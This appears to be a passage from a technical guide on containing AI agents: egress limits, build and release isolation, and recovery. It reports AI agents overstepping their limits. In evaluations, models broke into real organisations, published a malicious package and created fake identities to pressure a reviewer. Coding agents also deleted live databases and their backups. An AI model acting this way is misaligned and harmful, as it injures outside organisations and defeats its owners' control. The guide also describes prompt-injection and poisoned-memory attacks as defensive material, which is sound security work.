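### Anthropic's evaluation runs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

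The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. This boundary existed only in the prompt, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had noticed. In four runs, Claude couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, took login details and gained access to several hundred rows of that company's data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

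The test machines were separate from Anthropic's sensitive internal systems and had no access to them. This boundary protected Anthropic but not the three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not detected the break-ins.

The count of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, was too low. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Such incidents are harder to count when a company doesn't know which of its machines had internet access.

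Anthropic first attributed much of the behaviour to the false statement in the prompt, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may treat real companies as part of it, but has since called that explanation too strong. When researchers replayed the run that produced the malicious package and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt would therefore have been worth having, but it's a poor substitute for cutting off internet access. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

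These cases also support Willison's objection to the Rule of Two. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's secrets, but the agents still did harm by reaching other people's systems. Meta wrote the rule for prompt injection, so these cases don't refute it, but an owner shouldn't give an agent an open connection just because it has nothing confidential to leak.

### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

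The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

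In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

AISI expected agents to stay within the exercise but hadn't told them not to use the open internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.

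AISI enforced a sandbox around its own systems, but no agent tried to break out of it, so the incident is weak evidence of the sandbox's strength. General security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The monitoring limited how long the agents could continue but did not prevent the messages they had already sent.

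| Case | Only written down or assumed | Enforced | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents use the package service only for packages | No direct internet connection | The direct block, but agents went around it |
| Anthropic | The prompt says there is no internet | Separation from Anthropic's sensitive systems | That separation |
| AISI | Agents stay within the exercise | Sandbox around AISI's other systems | The sandbox, which no agent attacked |

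### Allowed sites, shared services and untested blocks

An agent can send data out through an allowed site if the site accepts uploads. OpenAI found an example in an unrelated task in May, when agents had permission to read web pages through a controlled cache. The agents used the cache to upload to Hugging Face, a site that a research agent has good reason to read. They then set up a small program there that fetched other pages for them, so permission to use one site gave them access to many. They used logins that strangers had exposed online, so keeping the company's own passwords away from them wouldn't have prevented this.

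A proxy can reduce the risk by allowing only read-only requests, removing any login details the agent adds and rejecting unlisted addresses within the site. It should also refuse sites that fetch other pages on request, such as translation or screenshot services, because the agent could use them to reach unlisted sites. For pages that seldom change, a saved copy is safer than a live connection. If the copy already exists, the outside site receives no request, so the agent's choice of page reveals nothing to it. OpenAI now limits its high-risk tests to a cached service of this kind, and allows it only when a task needs it.

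A shared internal service needs the same restrictions as the agents that use it, because an agent that takes over the service gains its connections. The owner's list of exits should therefore include every service the agent can reach and everything those services can reach. OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk tests from indirect as well as direct internet access. They also add a second, independent layer of network controls and are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. That last measure responds to the discovery that agents with administrative access had opened parts of OpenAI's internal systems to traffic from the internet.

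For packages, one solution is to split the service in two. An outer part downloads approved packages, and a one-way transfer copies them to an inner part that has no internet connection. Agents can reach only the inner part. An agent that took it over would control the packages, which is serious, but still couldn't reach the internet. Developers would have to wait for the next transfer to get a new package.

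An untested block is the easiest of these failures to prevent. Before each session, a program on the agent's machine can try to open an outside page, look up an outside domain name and reach an unlisted address through the proxy. If any attempt succeeds, the harness doesn't start. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection before the first run. OpenAI's problem would still have gone undetected, because the direct connection was closed and the way out depended on flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about.

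Strict limits also interfere with legitimate work. A research agent that can open only 50 addresses is of limited use, and AISI had given its agents internet access because they needed tools from it. AISI now plans to permit specific destinations for each exercise and to require a reason for allowing any internet access. OpenAI's guide warns that people who find the controls too awkward may move their work to a system with fewer controls. When the proxy refuses a request, its message to the user should therefore include the rule that applied and how to ask for an exception.

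## Isolating build and release systems

An agent with no internet connection can still harm strangers if it can change software that they install. Suppose the company in the running example also publishes a code library on npm, and its coding agent can write to the library's repository. An attacker who plants an instruction in the agent's memory can get it to add a harmful line to the library. The line goes out with the next release and reaches every customer who trusts the company enough to install it. An attacker could do the same through an agent with access to the build server or the company's npm account, and fewer people would see the code before its release.

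*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) explains that installing an npm package automatically runs any install scripts it contains, with the user's full privileges, before anyone has used the package. Only 2.2 percent of packages declare such scripts, but an average package implicitly trusts 79 others, and a malicious install script in any of them would run with the same privileges.

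One of the three routes in Matsuoka's deletion chain runs through a poisoned release. Isolating the builder so that the agent can't reach its credentials or inputs blocks that route but not the other two.

### From a commit to a customer's computer

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two ways to attack a release. In a build compromise, the attacker subverts the tools, scripts or dependencies that turn source code into a package. In a publishing compromise, the attacker steals a login or token and uploads a malicious package directly. A compromised coding agent can also put malicious code in the source itself, because its job is to change the source code.

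The company can place a control at each point that a change passes on its way to a customer.

1. Protected branch: the agent commits to a branch of its own. The repository refuses direct changes to the branch that releases come from, and nobody can rewrite that branch's history.
2. Review by a second identity: someone who didn't write the change approves its final version. If the agent edits the code after that, the reviewer has to look again.
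3. Pinned inputs: the project lists every dependency and build tool by hash, so the build can't silently pick up a newer, infected version.
4. A fresh builder without ambient secrets: each release gets a new machine, which the platform deletes afterwards. Ambient secrets are passwords and tokens that any program on a machine can read, and this machine has none.
5. Signed build provenance: the build platform signs a record of what it built and from which source, using a key that the build itself can't reach.
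6. A short-lived publishing token: under an arrangement called trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from one registered build job, which proves its identity each time. Nobody keeps a permanent token that an agent or a thief could find.
7. Verification by the consumer: before installing the package, the customer's software checks the signature and confirms that the record names the expected repository and build platform.

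With all these controls in place, the compromised agent can't write to the release branch, alter the builder or upload a package. It can only propose its harmful line, which will be released only if the reviewer misses it.

People therefore have to actually review the code. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry specification for software releases, requires at its highest level that two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch, and defines a trusted person as a human. If the agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it. If it uses a developer's account, the developer counts as one of the two, possibly without having read the code, and only one other person has to review it. Agents should therefore have their own accounts. Reviewers' accounts also have to belong to real people, since an agent in AISI's tests created fake identities to pressure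 a reviewer.

The same specification lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, from review. The robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. A language-model agent shouldn't get this exemption, because a stranger's email can change what it does even if its code stays the same.

New dependencies need review too, because agents sometimes choose packages that don't exist. Yang and colleagues describe "hallucination squatting", in which an attacker predicts the package names that models tend to invent and registers malicious packages under them. The agent then installs the attacker's code instead of getting an error message. Even a well-chosen tool may install other packages during setup, and these can run code before the agent uses the tool.

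### What the signatures certify

The full specification, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), is now at version 1.2. It grades the build and the source code separately.

| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, but is trivial to forge | The project uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | The repository preserves its history and records who changed what |
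| 3 | Builds can't influence each other or reach the signing key | The repository continuously enforces the organisation's own rules |
| 4 | None | Two trusted people review each change to a protected branch |

According to SLSA's *Build*, level 2 protects against tampering after the build and level 3 against tampering during it. The difference matters a lot when an attacker's code runs inside the build, as it does when a dependency is infected.

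These records are attestations, signed statements about software that a program can check. A separate framework, in-toto, provides a common format for them. Under its *Statement layer specification*, each statement lists the files it covers, the kind of claim, and the claim itself. It identifies files only by hash, so it still applies if a package is renamed, but not if a single byte changes.

The provenance statement for the company's library would identify the file by its hash and record which platform built it, from which revision of which repository, and with which settings. A customer could use it to detect a package that somebody swapped or built elsewhere. It wouldn't show whether the code is harmless, because the provenance would still be valid and accurate if the reviewer had missed the agent's harmful line.

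### Malicious packages with valid provenance

The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026 was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which planted hooks in coding agents. The attacker succeeded without forging anything. SLSA (2026) describes three weaknesses that the attacker used in sequence.

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project from an outside copy. One of TanStack's automated jobs ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
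2. That code put poisoned files in a cache, a store of earlier work that speeds up later builds. The release job used the same cache.
3. When the release job loaded the files, the attacker's code took the token that proved the job's identity from the machine's memory and published to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious versions' attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release job and build platform, so a customer who checked all three would still have installed the malware.

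Kurmi (2026), of the security firm StepSecurity, reported that the packages carried valid SLSA attestations at build level 3. SLSA's maintainers agree that the signatures were valid but dispute the level, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. A level 3 platform must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache and keep builds from accessing the signing identity. Either requirement would have stopped this attack after its first step. That conclusion follows from what the standard requires, although its maintainers have an interest in defending it. The standard doesn't cover the first step, so TanStack also had to stop running strangers' code with its own permissions.

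The one warning sign was that the release job failed when its tests detected a problem, but the stolen token had already been used to publish the packages. An alert for any package published during a failed job could have shortened the exposure by hours.

Grafana Labs was one of the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana delivers to users. Such tampering could have spread the infection to Grafana's customers.

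Three weeks later, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name, again with valid provenance. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a compromised maintainer account to put a counterfeit release job on short-lived branches. npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages, and protection on the main branch didn't help because the attackers never touched it. No control linked the first step to the sixth. A company should issue publishing tokens only to jobs on a protected branch, and its customers can require proof that the source revision went through review.

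### Four releases and where to cut them

Several earlier cases had simpler causes.

| Case | How the harmful code got out | Control that would have cut the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | An over-privileged token let an outsider commit a destructive instruction, which went into an official release | Review by a second person, before the build |
| Nx, a build tool, August 2025 | Attackers published malicious versions with a stolen npm token | Short-lived publishing tokens |
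| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | A worm stole publishing credentials and used them to infect more packages | Short-lived tokens, and installation on machines without secrets |
| Anthropic's test package, 2026 | A model in a hacking test published a malicious package of its own, which ran on 15 real systems | No internet access for the model, or a consumer rule against unreviewed packages |

In the Amazon case, no control prevented the damage, only the attacker's own syntax error.

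The Nx malware prompted coding agents already installed on victims' computers to find sensitive files. Trusted publishing would have left the attackers no permanent token to steal. But TanStack was compromised while using trusted publishing, so the method doesn't protect a release job that runs the attacker's code.

An isolated builder could not have stopped the model's package in Anthropic's test, because anyone can publish a new package on a public registry without breaking into a release system. Only the people installing packages or limits on the model's own network access could have stopped it.

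### What a consumer can check

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how well such checks work. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that ranks the evidence behind each release: trusted publishing is strongest, then provenance alone, then no evidence. If a new version has weaker evidence than any earlier version, pnpm refuses to install it. The idea is that someone with a stolen token will usually upload a package by hand, without the evidence that the normal release job produces.

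The rule blocked the latest version of 1.6 percent of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6 percent of recently updated ones. Of the 16 popular packages it blocked, 14 failed because of a single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand for an old version of the semver package. The rule could not distinguish this fix from an attack. Nearly a thousand public projects have since exempted that release.

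The rule also missed most attacks. Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5 percent of attacked npm packages had any earlier evidence to compare with. In a reconstruction of 12 incidents, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, and the attackers had enough access to get 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence.

A much simpler rule, refusing any release less than a day old, did better. It would have kept out 36 of the 41, because someone usually noticed the malware and the registry removed it within that time. This is probably the most worthwhile of the consumer checks, but it works only if somebody examines new releases while everyone else waits. It doesn't stop an implant that stays dormant for months, and it delays urgent security fixes by a day. pnpm now applies a one-day wait by default, but lets a newer release through if no older one meets the project's requirements.

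The better answer to the Red Hat attack is for the publisher to restrict which branches can publish. Users could instead check the exact signing identity, since the certificate names the branch. Santos-Grueiro tried this and got alerts on 75.8 percent of the packages that had at least two such signatures, largely because ordinary releases also come from different branches or version tags. Few users would keep reading those alerts.

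### Skills from public registries

Skills, the instruction packages that teach an agent a task, often reach users without any of these steps. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two community registries that did not vet their listings. One malicious skill, presented as a calculator, gave the attacker control of the user's computer.

The researchers first searched the collection for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the original collection. A single actor produced more than half of the malicious ones, mostly by imitating known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

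The true number was probably higher, because Liu and colleagues didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern. They also stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill triggered by a particular date or phrase could have passed. *MalSkills* (2026) used a different detector on a newer collection of about 150,000 skills and confirmed 400 malicious ones. Of these, 262 were in three registries that claim to run security checks.

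*MalSkillBench* (2026) reports that 86.3 percent of 703 malicious skills found in public repositories told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Reviewing and pinning the skill's own files wouldn't reliably stop this, because the harmful code comes from somewhere else. Checking provenance wouldn't help much either, since the attacker is the legitimate publisher. A company can instead keep an internal collection of reviewed skills and prevent agents from installing anything outside it. The agent then can't install the fake prerequisite, even if the skill's instructions convince it to try.

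### Agents inside the pipeline

Some companies also run agents on their build servers, for example to sort bug reports or comment on proposed changes. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project. If the agent reading these reports has the project's publishing rights, it gives outsiders the same opening as the first step of the TanStack attack, except that they only need to write text.

An agent with no secrets can still compromise a release. In the TanStack attack, the first job didn't need to publish anything, because it could poison a cache that the release job trusted. The agent should therefore run in a separate job that has read-only access to the code and shares no cache, storage or machine with releases. Its output should be something a fixed program can check, such as one label from a list. With these limits, an attacker who takes over the agent through a hidden instruction can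 at worst mislabel a bug report.

An agent can help reviewers find mistakes in the same way, but its approval shouldn't count as one of the two. The text it reviews may come from an attacker, or from another agent with the same implant.

### What isolation costs

The biggest drawback is probably the time people spend on review. A coding agent can write changes much faster than two people can read them, and reviewers under pressure will start approving changes they haven't understood. A company can keep full review for code that goes into releases and let agents work more freely on experiments that nobody will install.

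Builds also become slower when they can't share a cache freely. SLSA recommends storing cached work under a key derived from all of a build's inputs, so that a build with identical inputs can reuse it. But when a widely used dependency changes, much of the work has to be redone.

Moving to level 3 can also create a new target. On GitHub, projects currently reach level 3 by calling a shared release job instead of writing their own. This takes control away from each developer, but whoever controls the shared job can affect every project that uses it.

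A stronger check is to have an independent party rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results. This would expose a poisoned cache, because the rebuilder doesn't use it. A clean rebuild can reveal that a distributed package differs from the reviewed source, as happened in the recent npm and PyPI incidents that *Reproducibility is Not Enough* cites. But many untampered builds differ from one run to the next, for example because the compiler stores the current time in the file. Until the developers remove such differences, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. A match doesn't show that the source code is safe, since both builds would include any harmful line in it.

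*Kettle* (2026) avoids the need for identical rebuilds by running the build in a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator can't alter. The processor signs a record that ties the inputs and the build process to the finished file. Forging that record would require breaking the hardware's security. However, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a build from malicious source code would still get a valid signed record.

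These rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. When a serious flaw needs a fix within the hour, someone will want to publish it by hand, as semver's maintainer did. That requires letting a maintainer's own account publish, so an attacker who takes over the account can publish too. Customers who check the evidence may also mistake the fix for an attack. It is safer to prepare an emergency route in advance, with reviewers on call and the same isolated builder.

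## Preparing recovery the agent cannot touch

Even if a company isolates its release system, an agent with access to a live database can delete the company's own data in seconds. Failed recovery is the last condition in Matsuoka's deletion chain. Removing it doesn't undo the first deletion, as Matsuoka acknowledges, but it keeps the loss from becoming permanent or spreading across the fleet.

Recovery involves three separate tasks: stopping the agent, removing the compromise and restoring what was lost. Restoring the repositories, for example, leaves the poisoned rule in shared memory.

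### When agents deleted live data

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole Railway account, and used it to delete a storage volume. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately.

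TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that Railway later restored the data in about an hour from separate disaster backups. Railway keeps these offsite in case its own hardware fails.

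*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a similar loss in February. Grigorev was using Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud infrastructure with Terraform, which creates and removes infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The agent swapped in an older file that also listed his live course platform, then ran the command that destroys everything on the list. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

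Both customers got their databases back because the hosting company had a copy that the customer's credentials couldn't delete. Neither had planned for this. Earlier in April, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, Railway's staff had told another customer that a deletion through the same interface was permanent.

Others recovered less. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to recut the season from surviving raw footage. The story relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources, and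 the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

These accounts describe mistakes by agents, with no attacker involved. They can't show how often backups work, because a quickly reversed deletion seldom makes the news. They do show that a backup is little help if the credential used to delete the data can also delete the backup.

### Copies under another identity

The backup system should fetch its copies with its own read-only login, so that no agent, and no machine an agent uses, needs a credential for the backup store. After his accident, Grigorev made backups that Terraform doesn't manage and switched on deletion protection. He points out that anyone with the right access can still turn this protection off from the command line. Deletion protection would probably prevent another accident, but a compromised agent with administrator rights could turn it off before deleting anything.

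An agent that can't delete a backup might still shorten the retention period, the time the system keeps each copy, and let the system delete it. The retention period needs a lock that stops ordinary administrators from shortening it. It should also be set in days rather than as a number of copies. If the system keeps only the latest 30 copies, an agent that can request backups could make 30 new ones and cause the system to delete every good one.

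At least one backup should be offline or under separate administration. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that copies in another region didn't help because the deletion affected them too, and that the fund recovered from a backup held by another company. An update to the article adds that in May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A customer whose only backup was with Railway might have had to wait for Railway to come back online before recovering.

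The backup also has to suit the kind of loss. A month after the PocketOS incident, the Railway customer docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of recovery in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the database had destroyed its tables, and the customer had set up no backups. The customer was told that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume but couldn't reverse a command run inside an intact one. The thread doesn't mention an agent, but an agent with a database login can run the same command.

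Even an intact backup may fail to restore. In another support thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway confirmed that the customer's backups were safe, but every attempt to restore them failed. Grigorev now tests his backups with a program that builds a new database from the latest one each night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This is a good test of whether the backup works, but a poisoned memory store would also pass it.

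### A list of everything that persists

The company also needs logs that agents can't write to, and a list of every kind of persistent state. Guidance from the SANS Institute and Amazon, summarised by Help Net Security, recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter. Investigators can use those logs to find out what an agent read before it acted.

Matsuoka pairs each place where an implant can survive with a way to reset it.

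| State | How to reset it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and adapters | Install a known-good version and check its hash | Other models derived from the bad one |
| Templates and loading code supplied with the model | Reinstall them | They can change prompts while the weights stay the same |
| Memory, search indexes and saved experience | Rebuild from records of known origin | Summaries that repeat a deleted record |
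| Startup prompts and settings | Restore the signed configuration | Settings inside individual projects |
| Skills, plugins and hooks | Reinstall reviewed versions on a clean machine | Every password they could have read |
| Open conversations, emails and documents | Clear the conversations and quarantine the source | The trigger email, still in the inbox |
| Permissions and protected systems | Revoke and reissue permissions, then check the data | Files that the agent altered without deleting them |

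### When every copy contains the rule

Suppose an attacker plants a deletion rule in shared memory on day 0, and the trigger arrives on day 90. The company keeps daily copies for 35 days. Its oldest copy is from day 55, so every copy of the memory contains the rule.

In general, if the company discovers the rule on day t and keeps copies for R days, the oldest copy dates from day t − R. A copy from before day 0 exists only if

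R > t

Here that would mean keeping backups for more than 90 days. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. On day 90, the oldest monthly copy could date back only to day 1, which is a day too late. A longer retention period would fix this example, but an attacker who knows the period can choose a later trigger.

The repositories are easier to recover because the rule did not affect them before day 90, so the company can use the copy from day 89. Each kind of state may therefore need a copy from a different date. Restoring the whole system to one date would bring back either the rule or three-month-old code.

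Memory has to be rebuilt from the provenance of its records. The company could do this in five steps:

1. Make the old memory store read-only, keep it as evidence and start an empty one.
2. Use the external logs to find which records the agents retrieved just before the deletions.
3. Trace the harmful record back to its source, then forward to everything that agents derived from it.
4. Copy over records that come entirely from trusted sources. Rewrite any summary that mixes trusted and outside material, using only the trusted part.
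5. Review the remaining outside records before letting agents use any of them.

This also saves most of what the agents legitimately learned during the 90 days, which even a clean copy from before day 0 would lose. The rebuild depends on origin records that go back to day 0, so the company should keep the log of memory writes much longer than its full backups. This is affordable because the log stores each change only once. Without reliable origin records, the company has to discard the memory or have people review it. Even with them, a record from a deceived employee would still count as trusted and could survive the rebuild.

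### The response in order

Matsuoka would contain the agents before anyone looks for the implant, because cutting off their powers works whatever the cause. His advice, with some additions, gives this order:

1. Revoke the credentials of all agents and automated jobs, and end their open sessions.
2. Close egress, so that agents can't send out data or receive new orders.
3. Stop synchronisation and automatic forwarding, and make shared storage read-only.
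4. Preserve evidence by copying the logs, memory and settings, and recording the hashes of everything the agents were running.
5. Rebuild each kind of state on the list from a known-good source.
6. Rotate secrets, which means replacing every password and key that an agent could have read, even if there is no sign of theft.
7. Test the rebuilt agents on an isolated machine. The test should include a restart, the original trigger and some decoy files that a surviving rule would try to delete.
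8. Return powers gradually, starting with read access and leaving messaging and outside connections until last.

A person can't carry out the first three steps fast enough to stop a nine-second deletion. The SANS and Amazon guidance calls for running the containment measures at the same time and letting software suspend an agent, without human confirmation, once it crosses a set threshold. The software will sometimes suspend a healthy agent, which seems acceptable if the agent can delete databases but less so if it only drafts replies.

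Evidence has to be saved before anything is restored, because restoring can destroy it. Railway warns that restoring an old backup removes all the newer ones, and those might include the only record of what the agent changed. New secrets are issued after the rebuild because a contaminated agent could leak its new password as easily as its old one. The old credentials stopped working in the first step, so a thief can't use them during this delay.

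A business with angry customers can usually restore data for people to use before finishing all eight steps, as long as it has saved the evidence and keeps the agents disconnected.

### How a peer reinfects a restored agent

Suppose the company in the running example rebuilds its shared memory on Monday but overlooks one developer's laptop, which was switched off during the incident. The agent on the laptop has a local copy of the old memory. When the developer opens the laptop on Tuesday, the synchronisation program finds the deletion rule there but not in the shared memory. The program can't distinguish a deleted record from one that hasn't arrived yet, so it copies the rule back. By the afternoon every rebuilt agent can retrieve the rule again.

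The company could make the rebuilt memory accept only new credentials, and issue those only to agents that have been rebuilt. The laptop's old credential would then fail, and its agent couldn't read or write to the memory until somebody had rebuilt that agent too. This is a better defence than keeping a list of deleted records and refusing to accept them back, which would stop an exact copy but not a summary that the laptop's agent had written in its own words.

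An infected agent could reinfect a clean one by emailing it the rule, so the company should leave messaging between agents off until it has accounted for every machine on its list. It should also keep old disk images out of use until then, because a developer who restores a laptop from last month's image also restores the agent's memory from that month, which may contain the rule.

### Making actions reversible

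Recovery would be simpler if agents' actions came with an undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action a as reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ that exactly cancels it:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Running an action a and then its inverse a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. The paper calls the agent's own context always reversible, because the harness can cut it back to an earlier point. Cutting back the context doesn't undo anything the agent has already saved to memory.

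*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. The ability to reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, was the rarest of all.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, avoid much of this problem by delaying the effects. Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction, in three steps:

1. The agent works on a shadow copy of its files. Outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox.
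2. At the end, Cordon checks the whole sequence, including which results came from which sources.
3. If the sequence passes, Cordon saves the changes and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may contain something derived from the key. Cordon can stop the message because it is still in the outbox.

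Chen and colleagues tested 45 harmful workflows, all of which ended in a forbidden effect when there was no defence. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 before any effect occurred, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing local changes typically took 4.17 milliseconds. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it. However, the rollback tests covered only five prepared sequences, and Cordon can't recall a message after sending it. If an agent needs an outside reply before it can continue, its request also can't stay in the outbox until the end.

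Other systems let the agent act, then try to repair the result. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them, SagaLLM and STRATUS. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if something fails. It relies on a language model to write them, so a compromised model could write useless ones. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier point, and lets the agent keep information from its failed attempt. This makes sense after an ordinary mistake, but after an attack that information could include the attacker's instruction, so the agent should start again without it.

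A broker could also use reversibility to decide which calls need approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools on a five-level reversibility scale. A tool's rating can depend on its arguments and on whether the system saved the previous state. Among 2,158 recorded runs, there were 29 in which an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The paper's guard held that action for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

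The ratings themselves are less certain. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the draft ratings with the labels supplied with the tools for 481 tools, and found that the two disagreed for 118 of them. They also found that recovery depends on what has happened since the action. For example, if a colleague has edited a file after the agent overwrote it, restoring the old version may erase the colleague's work.

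Some undo options also expire. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that outside services state with each response whether the caller can undo the action, and until when. If a trip's hotel can be cancelled for 24 hours but its flight for only two hours, the agent has two hours to undo the whole booking. A cloud service might let a customer undo an action but still charge for it.

Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API too. Abdelwahab shows that the system marks the volume with a deletion time and waits until then to delete it. This would have let PocketOS undo the deletion on its own. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, and a volume deleted on Friday evening would be gone by Sunday evening.

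### What recovery can't bring back

Matsuoka claims that external recovery "cuts the duration term in every class" of attack. This is true in that revoking an agent's credentials shortens the time it can do harm or infect other agents.

The claim fails for harm that is complete as soon as it happens. Matsuoka's own data-theft chain has no condition about recovery, so even perfect backups can't break it.

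| Harm | What recovery can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | Restore a copy | The outage, and any work since the last copy |
| Poisoned memory or settings | Rebuild them | Decisions that people already made because of them |
| Stolen password | Replace it | Whatever the thief did while it worked |
| Stolen customer list | Stop further theft | The thief still has the list |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
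| Fraudulent payment | Ask the bank to return it | The money may be gone |
| Malicious package | Remove it from the registry | Systems that already installed it |

Recovery is therefore strongest against deletion and persistence. But a company that makes one copy a day, at 2 a.m., can still lose 21 hours of work to a deletion at 11 p.m., about the time Grigorev lost his database. More frequent copies reduce this loss. The company has to rely on the broker or the limits on destinations to stop a theft, an outgoing message or a payment before it happens. Since people's attention is limited, it makes sense to have them focus on approving these actions and to let agents work more freely on files the company can restore.

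Backups can make theft worse, because each one is another complete copy of the company's data. The company can encrypt them and keep the key under a separate identity, but then it also needs a safe copy of the key, because the backups are useless if an agent deletes the only one.

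## Testing whether the cuts hold

A control that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that works, so a company with all six controls still needs an assessor to attack them. Suppose the assessor emails one of the company's agents an instruction to delete a repository, and at the end of the day the repository is intact. Matsuoka separates four outcomes that could lie behind this:

- The agent recognised the attack.
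- The agent refused the instruction.
- The broker denied the deletion.
- The system recovered without loss.

Recognition and refusal depend on the model, so an owner can't rely on them when the model or its context is compromised. And if the agent refuses every attack during a test, the broker never receives a forbidden call, so the test can't show whether the broker would have blocked one.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, counted the model's proposals and the final effects separately. They ran 13 tasks on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack runs for each combination of model and defence. Their strictest broker allowed only the actions that the user's request called for. With this broker in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64 percent of runs, and the attack succeeded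 in 1.3 percent. For the larger model, the figures were 84 and 7.7 percent.

All the successful attacks were on one task, in which the agent wrote a false status report that it had permission to write. Each task had 12 attack runs and the larger model failed 12 times, so this attack worked every time on that model. A low average success rate for attacks can therefore include a task with no protection, and an assessor should ask for the results of each task.

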